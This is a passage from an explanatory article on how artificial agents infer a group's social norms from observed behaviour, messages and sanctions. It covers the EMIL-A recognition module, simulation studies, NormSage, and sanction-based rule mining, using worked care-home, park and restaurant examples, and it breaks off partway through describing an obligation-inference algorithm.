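# How artificial agents learn norms from observation

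## What an agent must find out when it joins a group

Norm identification is the task of working out a group's norms from what its members do and say. A norm is a shared rule that classifies behaviour as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and that an agent is physically able to break. The task comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots act in one environment. It is also called norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection (Oren and Meneguzzi, *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, 2020). In early work on such systems, human designers mostly wrote the rules. According to *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021), researchers who wanted agents to find the rules themselves have since tried data mining, plan recognition, Bayesian inference and logic-based learning, among other techniques.

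*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a care home to illustrate the problem. A new staff member has to learn on the first day where to walk without disturbing the residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. Nobody has written these expectations down, so the newcomer learns them by watching others and noticing corrections and reprimands. A care robot there faces the same problem.

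Suppose the robot records five things on its first morning. Nobody walks through the wall between the common room and the kitchen. Most residents take milk in their coffee. One orderly hums while pushing the trolley. People keep to the right in the corridor. When a visitor picks up the remote control and changes the channel, a nurse shakes her head. Only the last of these gives the robot much reason to suspect a norm, and it still can't tell what the norm is. The norm could be that visitors must not touch the remote, that nobody may change the channel during the news, or that anyone who wants to change it has to ask the residents first.

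### The task and how researchers score it

The robot is the observer, and its evidence consists of actions, messages and sanctions. A sanction is a response by others that punishes a violation or expresses disapproval of it. Models differ in how much of this evidence the observer gets. In Li and colleagues' model, the newcomer sees the whole room, every agent's action and a public mark on anyone the group has just sanctioned. In Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues' *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), the observer sees a path that another agent has taken, possibly only a segment of a longer one, and the points on it where somebody signalled disapproval. That observer must also know beforehand roughly which plans the others could be following, and if it has no better source, it may have to assume that they are built like itself.

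The observer must use this evidence to work out a set of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and the conditions under which each applies. A list of judgments on acts it has already seen would not cover new cases, such as a different visitor picking up the remote at a different hour.

Some studies measure success by whether the observer found the right rule. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* gave simulated robots a true norm and checked whether an observer could recover it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) measured only conduct, counting how often a newcomer's messages satisfied the hidden rule of a group of language-model agents. Li and colleagues measure both. They compare the newcomer's stated belief with the true norm, and separately count a trial as a success only if the newcomer finishes its own task without a violation.

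Behaving correctly and knowing the rule are separate abilities. A robot that copied everything its colleagues did, including their humming, might never be reprimanded and still not know which of the copied acts mattered. Another might state the rule perfectly and then break it through bad planning. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conceptual analysis by psychologists, philosophers and roboticists, argues that correct conduct alone is not enough. An agent that has learned only how to act can report that an action is "best" in a situation, but it cannot say whether a norm, a desire or a habit makes it so, and it cannot notice that two norms conflict, because it represents neither. This may not matter much for a robot that only has to avoid reprimands, but it matters once someone asks the robot to explain itself or expects it to object when others break the rule.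 Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, start from behaviour and define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. To attribute a sanction to a specific behaviour, an agent already needs something close to a rule.

In norm identification, an agent observes a group and tries to work out the rules it already has. This differs from norm synthesis, in which designers or a central authority devise rules to keep a system out of unwanted states and then broadcast them to the agents. It also differs from the study of norm emergence, which is about how a population comes to share a rule in the first place.

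### Four things that look like norms

An agent joining a group mostly cannot see what makes a behaviour norm-driven. Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them: a person follows a norm because she thinks that others follow it and that they believe everyone should. The agent sees the behaviour and has to guess at these beliefs. Several other causes produce patterns of behaviour that look much the same from outside.

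Physical limits can make everyone in a group behave alike without any norm. The residents of a house all walk around the kitchen wall because they cannot walk through it. Physical conditions that discourage an action without preventing it are harder to tell apart from norms. Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of two roads, one full of potholes and one where the police strictly enforce the speed limit. Drivers have reason to slow down on both. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone, including newcomers, knows about the potholes, so an observer can subtract their effect and look for a rule in the behaviour that remains.

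Personal preferences can be as widespread as norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* distinguishes the two by defining a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and also demand that others follow. Queuing for coffee is a norm under this definition because everyone expects the others to queue, whereas adding milk is a preference because many people do it without insisting that others do the same.

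A habit may belong to one member of a group or to many. Wynn and colleagues describe a group whose norm is to include a smiley face in every message, while one member writes in lowercase and another scatters exclamation marks. A newcomer should adopt the smiley face but not the other two habits. The orderly's humming is also one member's habit, but if all the orderlies hummed, a newcomer would find it harder to tell whether humming was a norm.

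Conventions that people follow because it suits them come closest to norms. People keep right in a corridor, for example, because they would bump into others if they walked on the left. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) separates conventions from social norms because conventions lack the expectation of sanctions. It separates moral rules from both because people follow those out of inner conviction, whatever others do. The line between conventions and norms is not sharp. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses the side of the road people drive on as its example of a convention, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts it among the norms that formal law also expresses. Both descriptions fit, because a driver on the wrong side risks a collision and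 a fine.

Even when an observer sees no sanctions, the behaviour itself can suggest a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* compares people queuing at an ice-cream stand with the same people eating ice cream afterwards. They queue in an orderly and nearly identical way, but they eat differently. Queuing also benefits others at the expense of the person doing it, since everybody would rather order on arrival. Uniformity, a sacrifice by the actor and a benefit to others each make a norm more likely, but none of them proves that one exists. The benefit to others would also be missing for a silly rule, which is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

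Theorists disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, and Leibo and colleagues define normative behaviour in terms of shared patterns of sanctioning. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* objects that a norm can exist even in a community that upholds it so well that it never needs to punish anyone. An agent that recognises norms only by punishment would miss the rules that everyone obeys.

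### The permissibility function

The difference between what an agent can do and what it may do has a simple formal version, which here follows Li and colleagues. Let s be the state of the environment, a an action and s′ the state that results. The environment fixes a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A transition is possible if this probability is greater than zero. A norm n leaves T alone and adds a second function, the permissibility function:

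w_n(s, a, s′) = 1 if the norm permits the transition, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a café has three exits and the norm is that everyone leaves by the left one. A customer beside the bottom door can step through it, but the norm forbids this, so w_n = 0. The customer can't walk through the wall next to the door, so no norm has to forbid that move. Every step of a walk across the room to the left door is possible and has w_n = 1. An agent that had learned only T would know that it could leave by any of the three exits, but not that it should use the left one.

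The function needs two refinements to fit real groups. When several agents are present, a is their joint action and each agent has its own value of w_n, because one person's move may be permissible only if nobody else is standing in a certain spot. Some norms also depend on the past, so the state s must include the relevant history. For example, if customers may sit down only after visiting the counter, s must include where each customer has been.

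Li and colleagues assume a simple link between sanctions and this function. If n* is the true norm, an agent's sanction signal is 1 − w_n*, so the group sanctions every violation and nothing else. Each act that the newcomer watches then reveals one value of the function, 0 if the group reacts and 1 if it does not. Cranefield and colleagues instead use three probabilities: that somebody notices a violation, that whoever notices it chooses to sanction it, and that somebody punishes an agent for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice or a purely personal value. Under those assumptions, a single reprimand is weak evidence that an act is forbidden, and the absence of one is even weaker evidence that it is allowed.

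Even in the clean version, an observer doesn't see most of w_n. A room with 100 cells and five possible actions has 500 combinations of position and action for a single agent, and there are 2^500 ways to label them permitted or forbidden. No observer will see enough behavior to label each combination separately. It needs candidate norms, which are short rules that each label many transitions at once. It can then discard the candidates that fit the evidence badly, although several may fit everything it has seen.

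### Kinds of norm, conditions and sanctions

A prohibition forbids an action, and a standard example is littering in a park. Here w_n is 0 for every transition in which someone drops rubbish on the ground. An obligation requires an action, such as paying in a café. An agent violates it by omission, which makes the violation harder to locate in time, because a customer who has not yet paid has done nothing wrong until they leave. Cranefield and colleagues place the violation at the end of the path, when it is certain that the agent will not take the required step.

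Permission to do something often means only that no norm prohibits it, but a permission can also be an exception to another norm, as when a restaurant bars dogs but admits guide dogs. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* uses permissions only as exceptions. In the restaurant example, the prohibition sets w_n to 0 for every dog, and the permission sets it back to 1 for guide dogs. An observer who has seen only guide dogs enter could easily conclude that the restaurant has no rule about dogs.

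Most norms are conditional. For example, the rule that a driver must stop at a red light does not apply when the light is green. Oren and Meneguzzi write a norm as three parts: whether it obliges or forbids, the context in which it applies, and the state or task it concerns. In their example, an agent is prohibited from being in London only while on a journey, so a traveller changing planes there violates the norm, but someone who is not travelling does not.

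Whether a norm applies can depend on the setting and on people's roles, as well as on the condition written into the rule. Leibo and colleagues observe that loud speech may be welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, people were asked which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of their answers were specific to the scene. Behavior that suits a judge may not suit a litigant, and an agent that watched a classroom without distinguishing teachers from students would wrongly conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

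The same analysis points out that norms come in degrees, from what people frown upon to what they forbid outright, and it suggests a scale on which 0 stands for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed. The two-valued w_n leaves out these degrees, which an agent needs if it has to choose which of two norms to break, but not if it only wants to avoid violations.

Sanctions are mostly mild. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell count any response that penalises someone's choice of behaviour, including mockery, criticism and exclusion from joint activities, and Bicchieri adds gossip and blacklisting. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes a park where one agent litters and another yells or shakes its head. A bystander can recognise the yell as disapproval without knowing what provoked it, because the litterer has also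 moved about and eaten. Other sanctions are even less informative. The group that Wynn and colleagues built punishes a newcomer by replying "No response" to its messages, with no hint of which rule it broke.

An agent can also learn from who delivers the sanction. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish a victim who retaliates based on a private sense of right and wrong from a third party who punishes based on the group's shared classification. If the only person annoyed about the remote control is the man whose film the visitor interrupted, the robot has learned something about that man, but not necessarily about the group. The nurse had no stake in the film, so her head-shake is better evidence of a norm.

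Approval is of limited help to an agent learning a group's norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes that nobody is praised for standing in line, because everyone expects compliance, and that an observer usually sees nothing when people comply with a prohibition.

### Why the group cannot simply hand over its rules

An agent that joins an open system may not be able to get a complete list of its norms. Agents come and go at any time, there may be no authority to brief them, and limited bandwidth can make even an existing code difficult to transmit. A list also goes out of date when the norms change. Many systems rely on assumptions that don't hold in these conditions. Oren and Meneguzzi describe designs in which neither the norms nor the membership ever changes, and every agent that joins learns all the norms at once.

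Often there is no list of a group's norms to give a new agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, which influence behaviour though no one has codified them. Leibo and colleagues argue that people cannot state such norms precisely, even though they largely agree on who is standing too close. Written signs are also rare, and spoken instruction in norms may be rarer still.

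Even if a member states a rule, the newcomer may not understand it, because agents from different designers may have no common vocabulary for the objects and actions involved. "Don't disturb the residents" is of little use to a robot whose designers never defined disturbance. The speaker may also be lying. A care home resident might falsely tell the robot that the rules entitle him to a second dessert. Cranefield and colleagues list malicious behaviour among the reasons why an agent cannot count on being told the norms.

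Language models learn a lot about social life from their training data, but Wynn and colleagues argue that norms differ too much between communities, and change too quickly, for that knowledge to be enough. A robot that knows how care homes usually work, for example, still has to find out who controls the television in the one it joins.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* concludes that observation alone provides too little data to capture how closely human norms depend on context. The paper recommends that an agent start with a basic set of legal, moral and social norms, update them from instruction, observation and disapproval, and ask for advice when it is unsure. Some of the people it asks will be poor teachers, and a few will try to corrupt it, so the proposal depends on the rest of the community to make up for them.

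## Sorting messages and behaviour into norms and ordinary facts

Suppose a nurse tells the care robot on its first morning, "You must answer when asked." The robot has also noticed that most residents take milk in their coffee. It needs a procedure for recognising the nurse's sentence as a sign of a possible norm and the milk as an ordinary fact about the residents. EMIL-A, an agent architecture from the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, includes such a procedure. *On the Immergence of Norms* (2007) first described EMIL-A. In the paper, "immergence" means the process by which a norm in a group enters the minds of the members, who then change their behaviour to conform.

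The architecture belongs to EMIL, a three-year project funded by the European Commission on how new norms arise and spread. In *Emergence In the Loop*, Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini explain that the project was reacting to game theorists, who mostly treated norms as conventions, and to philosophers of law, who treated them as commands issued by an authority. The three researchers wanted a theory that placed norms between mere convention and pure coercion, and they describe a norm, intuitively, as "a legitimate prescription". On that view, an observer cannot find norms just by counting what people do.

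Many earlier designs for norm-following agents extend the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has committed to. One extension, BOID, adds obligations, but the designer has to define them. *Simulation and NorMAS*, a survey of norm simulations by Balke, Cranefield and colleagues, says that a BOID agent has only a factual interface with the world, while an EMIL-A agent also has a normative one. An EMIL-A agent can therefore conclude from an event that a norm exists.

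### How the recognition module works

*How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes the module in detail. It outputs a normative belief, meaning a belief that a certain behaviour is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in a certain situation. Two further modules then determine whether the agent adopts the norm as a goal and whether it acts on that goal.

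Each input reaches the module as a vector with four elements, (X, α, T, Y). X is the source, meaning the agent that acted or spoke. α is the action in question, T is the type of input and Y is the observer. An input can be a behaviour, which covers both actions and reactions, or one of four types of message:

- An assertion describes a state of the world, as in "When asked, Paul answers."
- A request asks for an action, as in "Could you answer when asked?"
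- A deontic says what someone must do, must not do or may do, as in "You must answer when asked."
- A normative valuation calls conduct right or wrong, polite or impolite, as in "It is impolite not to answer when asked."

The action α is the same in all four examples, but the messages have different effects because the module uses two kinds of memory. The normative board is a long-term store of the norms the agent already believes in, ordered by salience, a measure of how active each norm appears to be in the group. The module processes new inputs in a working memory with two layers.

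The module first checks whether an input matches a norm on the board and, if it does, updates that norm's salience. If nothing matches and the input is a deontic or a valuation, it goes straight to the second layer of the working memory and opens a candidate norm, such as "One must answer when asked." Behaviours, assertions and requests do not go there directly. Deontics and valuations do because, like norms, they sort conduct into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas an assertion only reports that something happens and a request may express only what the speaker wants.

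When the module turns "you must" into "one must", it turns a remark made to one agent into a rule for everybody. This is often right, but the nurse may have meant that only robots, or only staff, must answer, and not residents. The vector has no separate element for the people the rule covers or for the condition under which it applies. In this example, the condition "when asked" is part of α.

Once a candidate is open, the agent pays closer attention to further inputs with the same content, and the module stores them in the first layer, where they can now count as evidence for the candidate. When the evidence passes a normative threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves to the board. Cecconi and colleagues define the threshold as the percentage of the population that complies. If no further instance of α arrives within a fixed time t, the candidate leaves the working memory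 and the agent forgets it.

This definition leaves a programmer with several choices, which John Bradford faced when he rebuilt one of the group's simulations. In *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*, he points out that the threshold could refer to a number of agents or to a proportion of them, and that it could cover only the agents in the observer's current setting or those in every setting. He settled on a running proportion over the whole time the observer spends in a setting. It is also unclear how much an assertion or a request should add to a frequency of observed behaviour.

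### "You must answer when asked"

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot accepts a candidate norm once it has evidence about at least five agents and at least 75% of them comply. It drops a candidate after a day without a new instance. An assertion counts as evidence about the agent it describes. A request counts as a new instance but does not change the percentage.

| Step | What the robot sees or hears | Type | Result |
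|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana answers a question | Behaviour | No candidate is open, so the robot discards the input |
| 2 | Carla says, "You must answer when asked" | Deontic | The candidate "One must answer when asked" opens |
| 3 | Dev answers a question | Behaviour | 1 of 1 agents complies |
| 4 | Eva ignores a question | Behaviour | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | Farid says, "When asked, Paul answers" | Assertion | 2 of 3 |
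| 6 | Gita says, "Could you answer when asked?" | Request | Still 2 of 3, and the day starts again |
| 7 | Hugo answers a question | Behaviour | 3 of 4, or 75%, but from too few agents |
| 8 | Ines answers a question | Behaviour | 4 of 5, or 80%, and the candidate becomes a normative belief |

If someone now tells the robot that it is impolite not to answer, the remark matches a norm on the board and affects only that norm's salience.

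Without Carla's remark in step 2, the robot would have formed no normative belief, even after seeing nearly everyone answer questions, because it would have had no open candidate norm to which it could add the evidence. Similarly, however many residents take milk in their coffee, the robot stores no norm about milk unless someone says that one must take it or that black coffee is bad manners.

Carla's remark would not have been enough on its own either. If four of the five agents had ignored the questions put to them, compliance would have been 20% and the candidate would have stayed a candidate. If nobody had mentioned answering or asked anyone anything for a day, the candidate would have expired. Cecconi and colleagues explicitly require both that others transmit the prescription and that the observer see the corresponding actions, which show that the norm is active. The second condition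 partly protects the robot from obsolete rules and from people who invent rules for their own benefit. The resident who claims that the rules entitle him to a second dessert can open a candidate, but he can't make the other residents do the same.

A liar would do better to lie about something everyone already does. If he says, "You must take milk in your coffee," his remark creates a candidate norm, and the residents' ordinary breakfast habits provide enough matching behaviour to pass the threshold. An honest speaker can cause the same error by using "must" in a recommendation, such as "You must try the soup" on a cold day, when most people may well try it. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, list lying among the unsolved problems in learning from communication. The input vector records who said what, so an agent could in principle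 give less weight to a speaker who had misled it before, but the steps that Cecconi and colleagues describe do not include this.

The module also misses some norms. It may never open a candidate for unspoken rules, such as how close to stand in conversation. It easily opens one for a speed limit that most drivers exceed, since there are signs along the road, but the candidate then fails the threshold even if the police fine drivers every day. Compliance with prohibitions is mostly invisible, so the robot would struggle to count the people who obey "You must not change the channel." A candidate for a rule about what to do in a fire may expire long before the first fire.

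A sanction can supply the missing message if it comes with words. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues distinguish a penalty that only makes an action less worthwhile from one that also tells the offender that a norm forbids it. They want EMIL-A agents to infer the normative information in both, whether somebody states it or only implies it. When the nurse says "You can't just change the channel", she gives the robot a deontic. If she only shakes her head, the robot sees a reaction, which counts as behaviour, and must still work out what provoked it.

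### Norm recognisers and imitators

The EMIL researchers built simulations to find out how such a module affects a whole population. They opposed models in which agents conform by imitating each other without thinking. Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009) argue in *Normal = Normative?* that a norm is a behaviour that spreads because the corresponding commands and beliefs spread too. If so, a population that can form normative beliefs should develop differently from a population of imitators.

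*Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013) compares imitators with norm recognisers in a deliberately fragmented world. As Bradford describes the original design, there are four settings with three actions in each. Two of the actions exist only in that setting, and the third is available in all four, such as standing in line, which people can do in a shop as well as at a station. Agents move through the settings in different orders and stay in them for different lengths of time. An imitator has no memory and copies the most common action in its current setting. A norm recogniser exchanges messages with others, stores the norms it accepts and follows them whatever the agents around it are doing.

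The norm recognisers converged on the action that was available everywhere, and did so better than the imitators. The design suggests that this is because a recogniser keeps its normative board when it enters a new setting, while an imitator starts again by copying the local majority. A norm about an action that exists only in the shop is useless at the station, so the only norm a recogniser can apply everywhere is the one about the shared action.

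Bradford objects that this makes the result depend on the shared action. In his view, the original model in effect defines a norm as any action that several settings share. He asks whether the recognisers would still do better if the settings shared no action, or many. He also thinks the setup is unrealistic, because people who stand in line are waiting to do something else. If every agent in every setting only queues, nothing distinguishes a shop from a station. The objection is strong. Norm recognition may still help agents carry a rule from one setting to another, but the objection weakens the broader claim that recognisers are better at converging.

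His own version shows how a program can enforce the double condition with numbers. Instead of separate message types, it gives every message a strength m of at most 1, so that a weak message stands for an assertion and a strong one for a normative valuation. When a message about an action arrives, the program computes

new strength = (old strength)² + strength of the message,

and after each time step it subtracts a fixed amount for forgetting. The agent accepts the action as a norm only if observed compliance exceeds its personal threshold and the accumulated strength exceeds 1. With no earlier messages, the old strength is 0, so a single message can never be enough. Suppose the agent forgets 0.2 per step and receives a message of strength 0.6. The total is 0.6 and falls to 0.4. A second message of strength 0.9 raises it to 0.4² + 0.9 = 1.06, which passes. A steady stream of weak messages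 at 0.3 per step, on the other hand, levels off at about 0.31 and never gets there. Under these settings, repeated assertions can't turn a habit into a norm. The formula and the random thresholds, which range from 0 to 70%, are Bradford's own, so the numbers illustrate the idea without reproducing the original simulation.

In *Normal = Normative?*, Campennì and colleagues also introduced a sudden barrier that stopped agents from moving between settings, and found that this made it easier for new norms to arise. Agents with the recognition module could form new normative beliefs about actions, and new norms from those beliefs, even if those actions were not the most frequent.

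This is consistent with the frequency threshold, because an action can pass the threshold without being the most common one. Suppose half the agents behind a barrier choose action A, 35% choose B and 15% choose C, and an observer with a threshold of 30% has heard only that one must do B. A and B both pass the threshold, but only B has an open candidate, so B becomes the norm for this observer. An imitator would do A, the most common action.

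### The three-coloured world

Cecconi and colleagues used a simpler world, a flat grid whose cells the agents paint red, black or grey. An agent can pursue three goals, each with some probability: to interfere as little as possible with the colours already there, to use the same colour as its neighbours, or, if it can recognise norms, to use the colour that its most salient norm prescribes. The first goal depends on a formula. Let R, B and G be the numbers of red, black and grey cells that the agent can see. Then

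- painting a cell red causes interference of 2B + 0.75G,
- painting it black causes 2R + 0.75G,
- painting it grey causes 0.75(R + B).

If an agent sees three red cells, four black and two grey, the interference values are 9.5 for red, 7.5 for black and 5.25 for grey, so grey causes the least interference. But if all nine cells are red, another red cell causes none, while a grey one causes 6.75. Agents in an entirely red world therefore have no reason to change from red, even though grey causes less interference in a mixed world.

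The norm recognisers also send each other deontics such as "You must use grey when colouring the world", which can name any of the three colours. The researchers varied the share of recognisers in the population and averaged thirty runs for each condition. They used a simplified EMIL-A in which only the recognition module guided normative decisions.

Without norm recognisers, every world ended up in a single colour, which could be red, black or grey. With recognisers, the final worlds contained more grey cells, and many kept two or even three colours. The number of two-colour outcomes, which always included grey, rose linearly with the share of recognisers. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce a regularity but doesn't ensure a good one. If grey stands for behaviour that causes less conflict or less damage to the environment, norm recognition moved the population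 towards better behaviour.

That conclusion depends on reading grey as the socially better choice, which the researchers say is an interpretation from outside the model. They also do not trace how messages that could prescribe any colour came to favour grey. The thirty runs give some assurance that the pattern was not a single accident, but all used the same rules and interference weights.

None of these simulations measures whether an observer finds the right rule. The three-coloured world starts with no norm, so a recogniser that comes to believe "One must use grey" is helping to create a norm and can't be right or wrong about an existing one. Balke and colleagues note that agents may infer different norms because they have made different observations. Such differences are part of the subject when studying how norms arise. But a newcomer to an established group could be mistaken about its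 norms, and the simulations do not show how often that would happen.

### Does the observer already need to know what a norm is?

Cranefield and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the EMIL approach. They argue that it assumes the observer can already interpret normative statements and so has an implicit notion of a norm. Somebody new to a society may not know what the norms could be or why one agent is punishing another. They summarise the approach as treating the more prevalent of two behaviours as the norm. That summary leaves out the message condition, which Cecconi and colleagues had spelled out in 2013. If anything, this condition strengthens the objection, because the module can't open a candidate norm until it has interpreted a deontic or a valuation.

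Understanding the word "must" is different from knowing what a particular group requires. A traveller who speaks good Italian knows that *vietato* means "forbidden" but still has to find out what is forbidden in a given church. EMIL-A starts with this kind of general understanding and learns what the group requires. Cranefield and colleagues' observer also starts with prior knowledge. It can recognise sanctions, and its designers give it a fixed set of forms that a norm may take. It would be hard to build an observer that could infer norms without any prior idea of what a norm looks like.

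The reply works only if the observer understands the group's language. A robot that shares no vocabulary with the other agents cannot tell a deontic (a statement of what is required, forbidden or permitted) from a statement of fact, and EMIL-A gives it no other way to start considering a candidate norm. The robot would have to rely on actions and recognisable nonverbal signals of disapproval.

### From labelled messages to ordinary language

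In the simulations, each message comes labelled with its type, so the agent never has to decide whether a sentence is a request or a deontic. People don't label what they say, and the form of a sentence can differ from its meaning. "Could you answer when asked?" is formally a request, but from an irritated supervisor it is closer to a reprimand. "We don't do that here" looks like an assertion but usually states a prohibition. An agent that learns from speech must work out the action, the type and the implied audience from the sentence before a module like EMIL-A's can process it.

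*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021), by Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, describes a system that people without technical training can teach in ordinary language. The system represents both what is normal and what is normative, so it can learn from one sentence that people usually do something and from another that they ought to. EMIL-A makes a similar distinction between assertions and deontics, but Olson and Forbus' system has to find the difference in the text.

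NormSage, which Yi Fung and colleagues presented in 2023, extracts norms from conversations. It prompts GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, to propose candidate norms from dialogues in English and Chinese. It then prompts the model again to check whether each candidate is correct and relevant to the conversation, and to explain its answer. NormSage can use the same kind of check to determine whether speakers in a new conversation follow or break a given norm. It can also propose norms that nobody has stated. If a guest apologises at length for arriving ten minutes late, the dialogue suggests a norm of punctuality even though nobody uses the word "must".

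NormSage uses a language model's judgment to confirm a candidate norm, whereas EMIL-A waits to see whether other members of the group comply. A language model trained on a lot of text about punctuality may approve the candidate because it holds in many societies, even if everyone in this guest's circle arrives an hour late and the apology was a joke. An agent could combine the two methods by using a language model to propose candidates from conversation and then counting how often the people around it comply. It would still have trouble with rules that people mostly break, because the evidence for those rules is in how others react to violations.

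## Inferring rules from the events that come before a sanction

When the nurse shook her head at the visitor, the care robot could tell that she disapproved, but not what she disapproved of. In the previous few minutes the visitor had come in, sat down, picked up the remote control and changed the channel. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, Stephen Cranefield, Maryam Purvis and Martin Purvis at the University of Otago developed a method for this situation. Their observer collects a number of sanctions, then searches its record of earlier events for something the sanctioned agents had in common. Because the method starts from sanctions, it can find a rule that nobody has put into words, whereas EMIL-A starts from a statement such as "You must answer when asked" and then checks what people do.

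The researchers assume that the observer has learned from experience to recognise a yell or a shake of the head as disapproval. In their model, an agent that yells may be acting on a personal norm, its own view of how others should behave, but the observer tries to infer a group norm.

### Prohibitions: litter in the park

The technique comes from association rule mining, a branch of data mining that looks for things that tend to occur together. A shop might use it to discover that most people who buy nappies also buy beer. An algorithm called WINEPI does this for ordered events, finding sequences that recur within a short stretch of time. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* adapts WINEPI to a virtual park where agents move about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and a few agents shout at litterers.

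The observer remembers what happened over a limited period, such as the last 20 time steps. For every sanction in that period, it extracts an episode, which is the last few things the sanctioned agent did beforehand. The number of events in an episode is the window size. The observer then calculates the share of episodes that contain each event and each short sequence of events. An event or sequence becomes a candidate norm if its share reaches the identification threshold, such as 50%.

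In the study's worked example, the window size is three and the observer has seen ten sanctions. With e for eating, l for littering and m for moving, the episodes are:

e-l-m, l-e-l, m-e-l, e-l-e, e-l-e, l-e-l, e-e-l, m-e-l, e-l-m, e-l-e

Eating and littering each appear in all ten episodes, and moving appears in four. With a threshold of 50%, the observer discards moving. It then forms ordered pairs from the two remaining events and counts the episodes in which the second event directly follows the first. Eating then littering occurs in all ten episodes, littering then eating in five, eating twice in one, and littering twice in none. The observer keeps the first two pairs and builds two sequences of three from them, eating-littering-eating and littering-eating-littering, but discards both because they occur in only three and two episodes. Four candidates remain: eating, littering, eating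 then littering, and littering then eating. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only littering then eating.

Building longer sequences out of shorter ones that have already passed saves a lot of counting. With a window of three, 3 kinds of event allow 39 sequences (3 + 9 + 27), but 24 kinds allow 14,424. The researchers ran the system with 8, 16 and 24 kinds of event and report consistent results, though more kinds required more computation. They also changed WINEPI so that a sequence could contain the same event twice in a row, because a group might tolerate one dropped wrapper but punish two. Their example is an auction house that forbids people who have won three items of the same type in a row to bid for a fourth.

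The agents in the park punish only littering, but an agent has to eat before it has any rubbish to drop, so eating is an equally strong candidate for the prohibited action. The observer therefore asks a nearby agent which action is prohibited.

The choice of what to count affects how serious this problem is. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues first counted a single event only if it came immediately before the sanction. Under this method, littering scores 50% and eating 30% in the same ten episodes, so a threshold of 50% excludes eating by itself as a candidate. They tested the method on 100 agents who could all see one another. Five of the agents punished littering, each reacting to a piece of litter with a probability of only 6%. At a threshold of 45%, the remaining candidates were littering and the sequence of eating then littering.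 This method makes good use of timing, but it depends on quick punishers. If the litterer takes two steps before anyone shouts, the method counts a harmless step instead of the littering.

A strict threshold can also remove the correct norm. In another simulation with 100 agents, Savarimuthu and colleagues had four agents punish litterers and examined one observer's candidate norms. Eating preceded every sanction the observer had seen, but littering appeared in only half of its episodes, presumably because some litterers had started another meal before anyone reacted. At a threshold of 50%, littering was among its three candidates. At 100%, the only candidate was eating, which nobody punished. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* reports a run with the same mix of agents in which littering remained a candidate at 100%, along with eating and the sequence of the two. The difference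 suggests that an observer shouldn't rely on a single threshold.

The researchers also tested whether inferring norms helped the agents. They set up one society with punishers and one without, and let agents move to the one that satisfied them more. Litterers gathered where nobody punished them, and the other agents gathered where there were no litterers. When the agents could also infer norms, the two groups separated 100 iterations earlier. A litterer that had recognised the rule could stop littering and leave, and a non-litterer could decide to stay.

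### Obligations: an event that did not happen

When a waiter yells at a customer for leaving no tip, the reason is harder for an observing agent to infer, because the agent records only events that happened and so has no record of the missing tip. There are also countless other things the customer did not do, such as singing or shaking the waiter's hand. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, solve this by comparing the sanctioned customers with others who behaved similarly but were not sanctioned. If the others all did something that the sanctioned customers did not, its absence may have provoked the waiter.

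The table shows seven episodes, invented for this report and modeled on the researchers' restaurant example. Some are short because the observer's memory begins after the customer arrived, or because the customer is still at the table.

| Customer | What the observer recorded | Sanction at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order, eat, pay, depart | Yes |
| 2 | arrive, order, eat, pay, depart | Yes |
| 3 | pay, depart | Yes |
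| 4 | arrive, order, eat, pay, tip, depart | No |
| 5 | eat, pay, tip, depart | No |
| 6 | arrive, order, eat | No |
| 7 | arrive, order | No |

The researchers call their procedure the Obligation Norm Inference algorithm. It has four steps:

1. The observer cuts its record into episodes, each covering the dealings between two agents, here a customer and the waiter.
2. It puts the episodes with a sanction in one list and those without a sanction in another.
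3. It looks for sequences that are common in the sanctioned list. At a threshold of 100%, it finds paying, departing, and paying then departing.
4. For each of these sequences, it picks out the unsanctioned episodes that contain it and looks for longer sequences that are common among them. These must include the original sequence and reach a second threshold.

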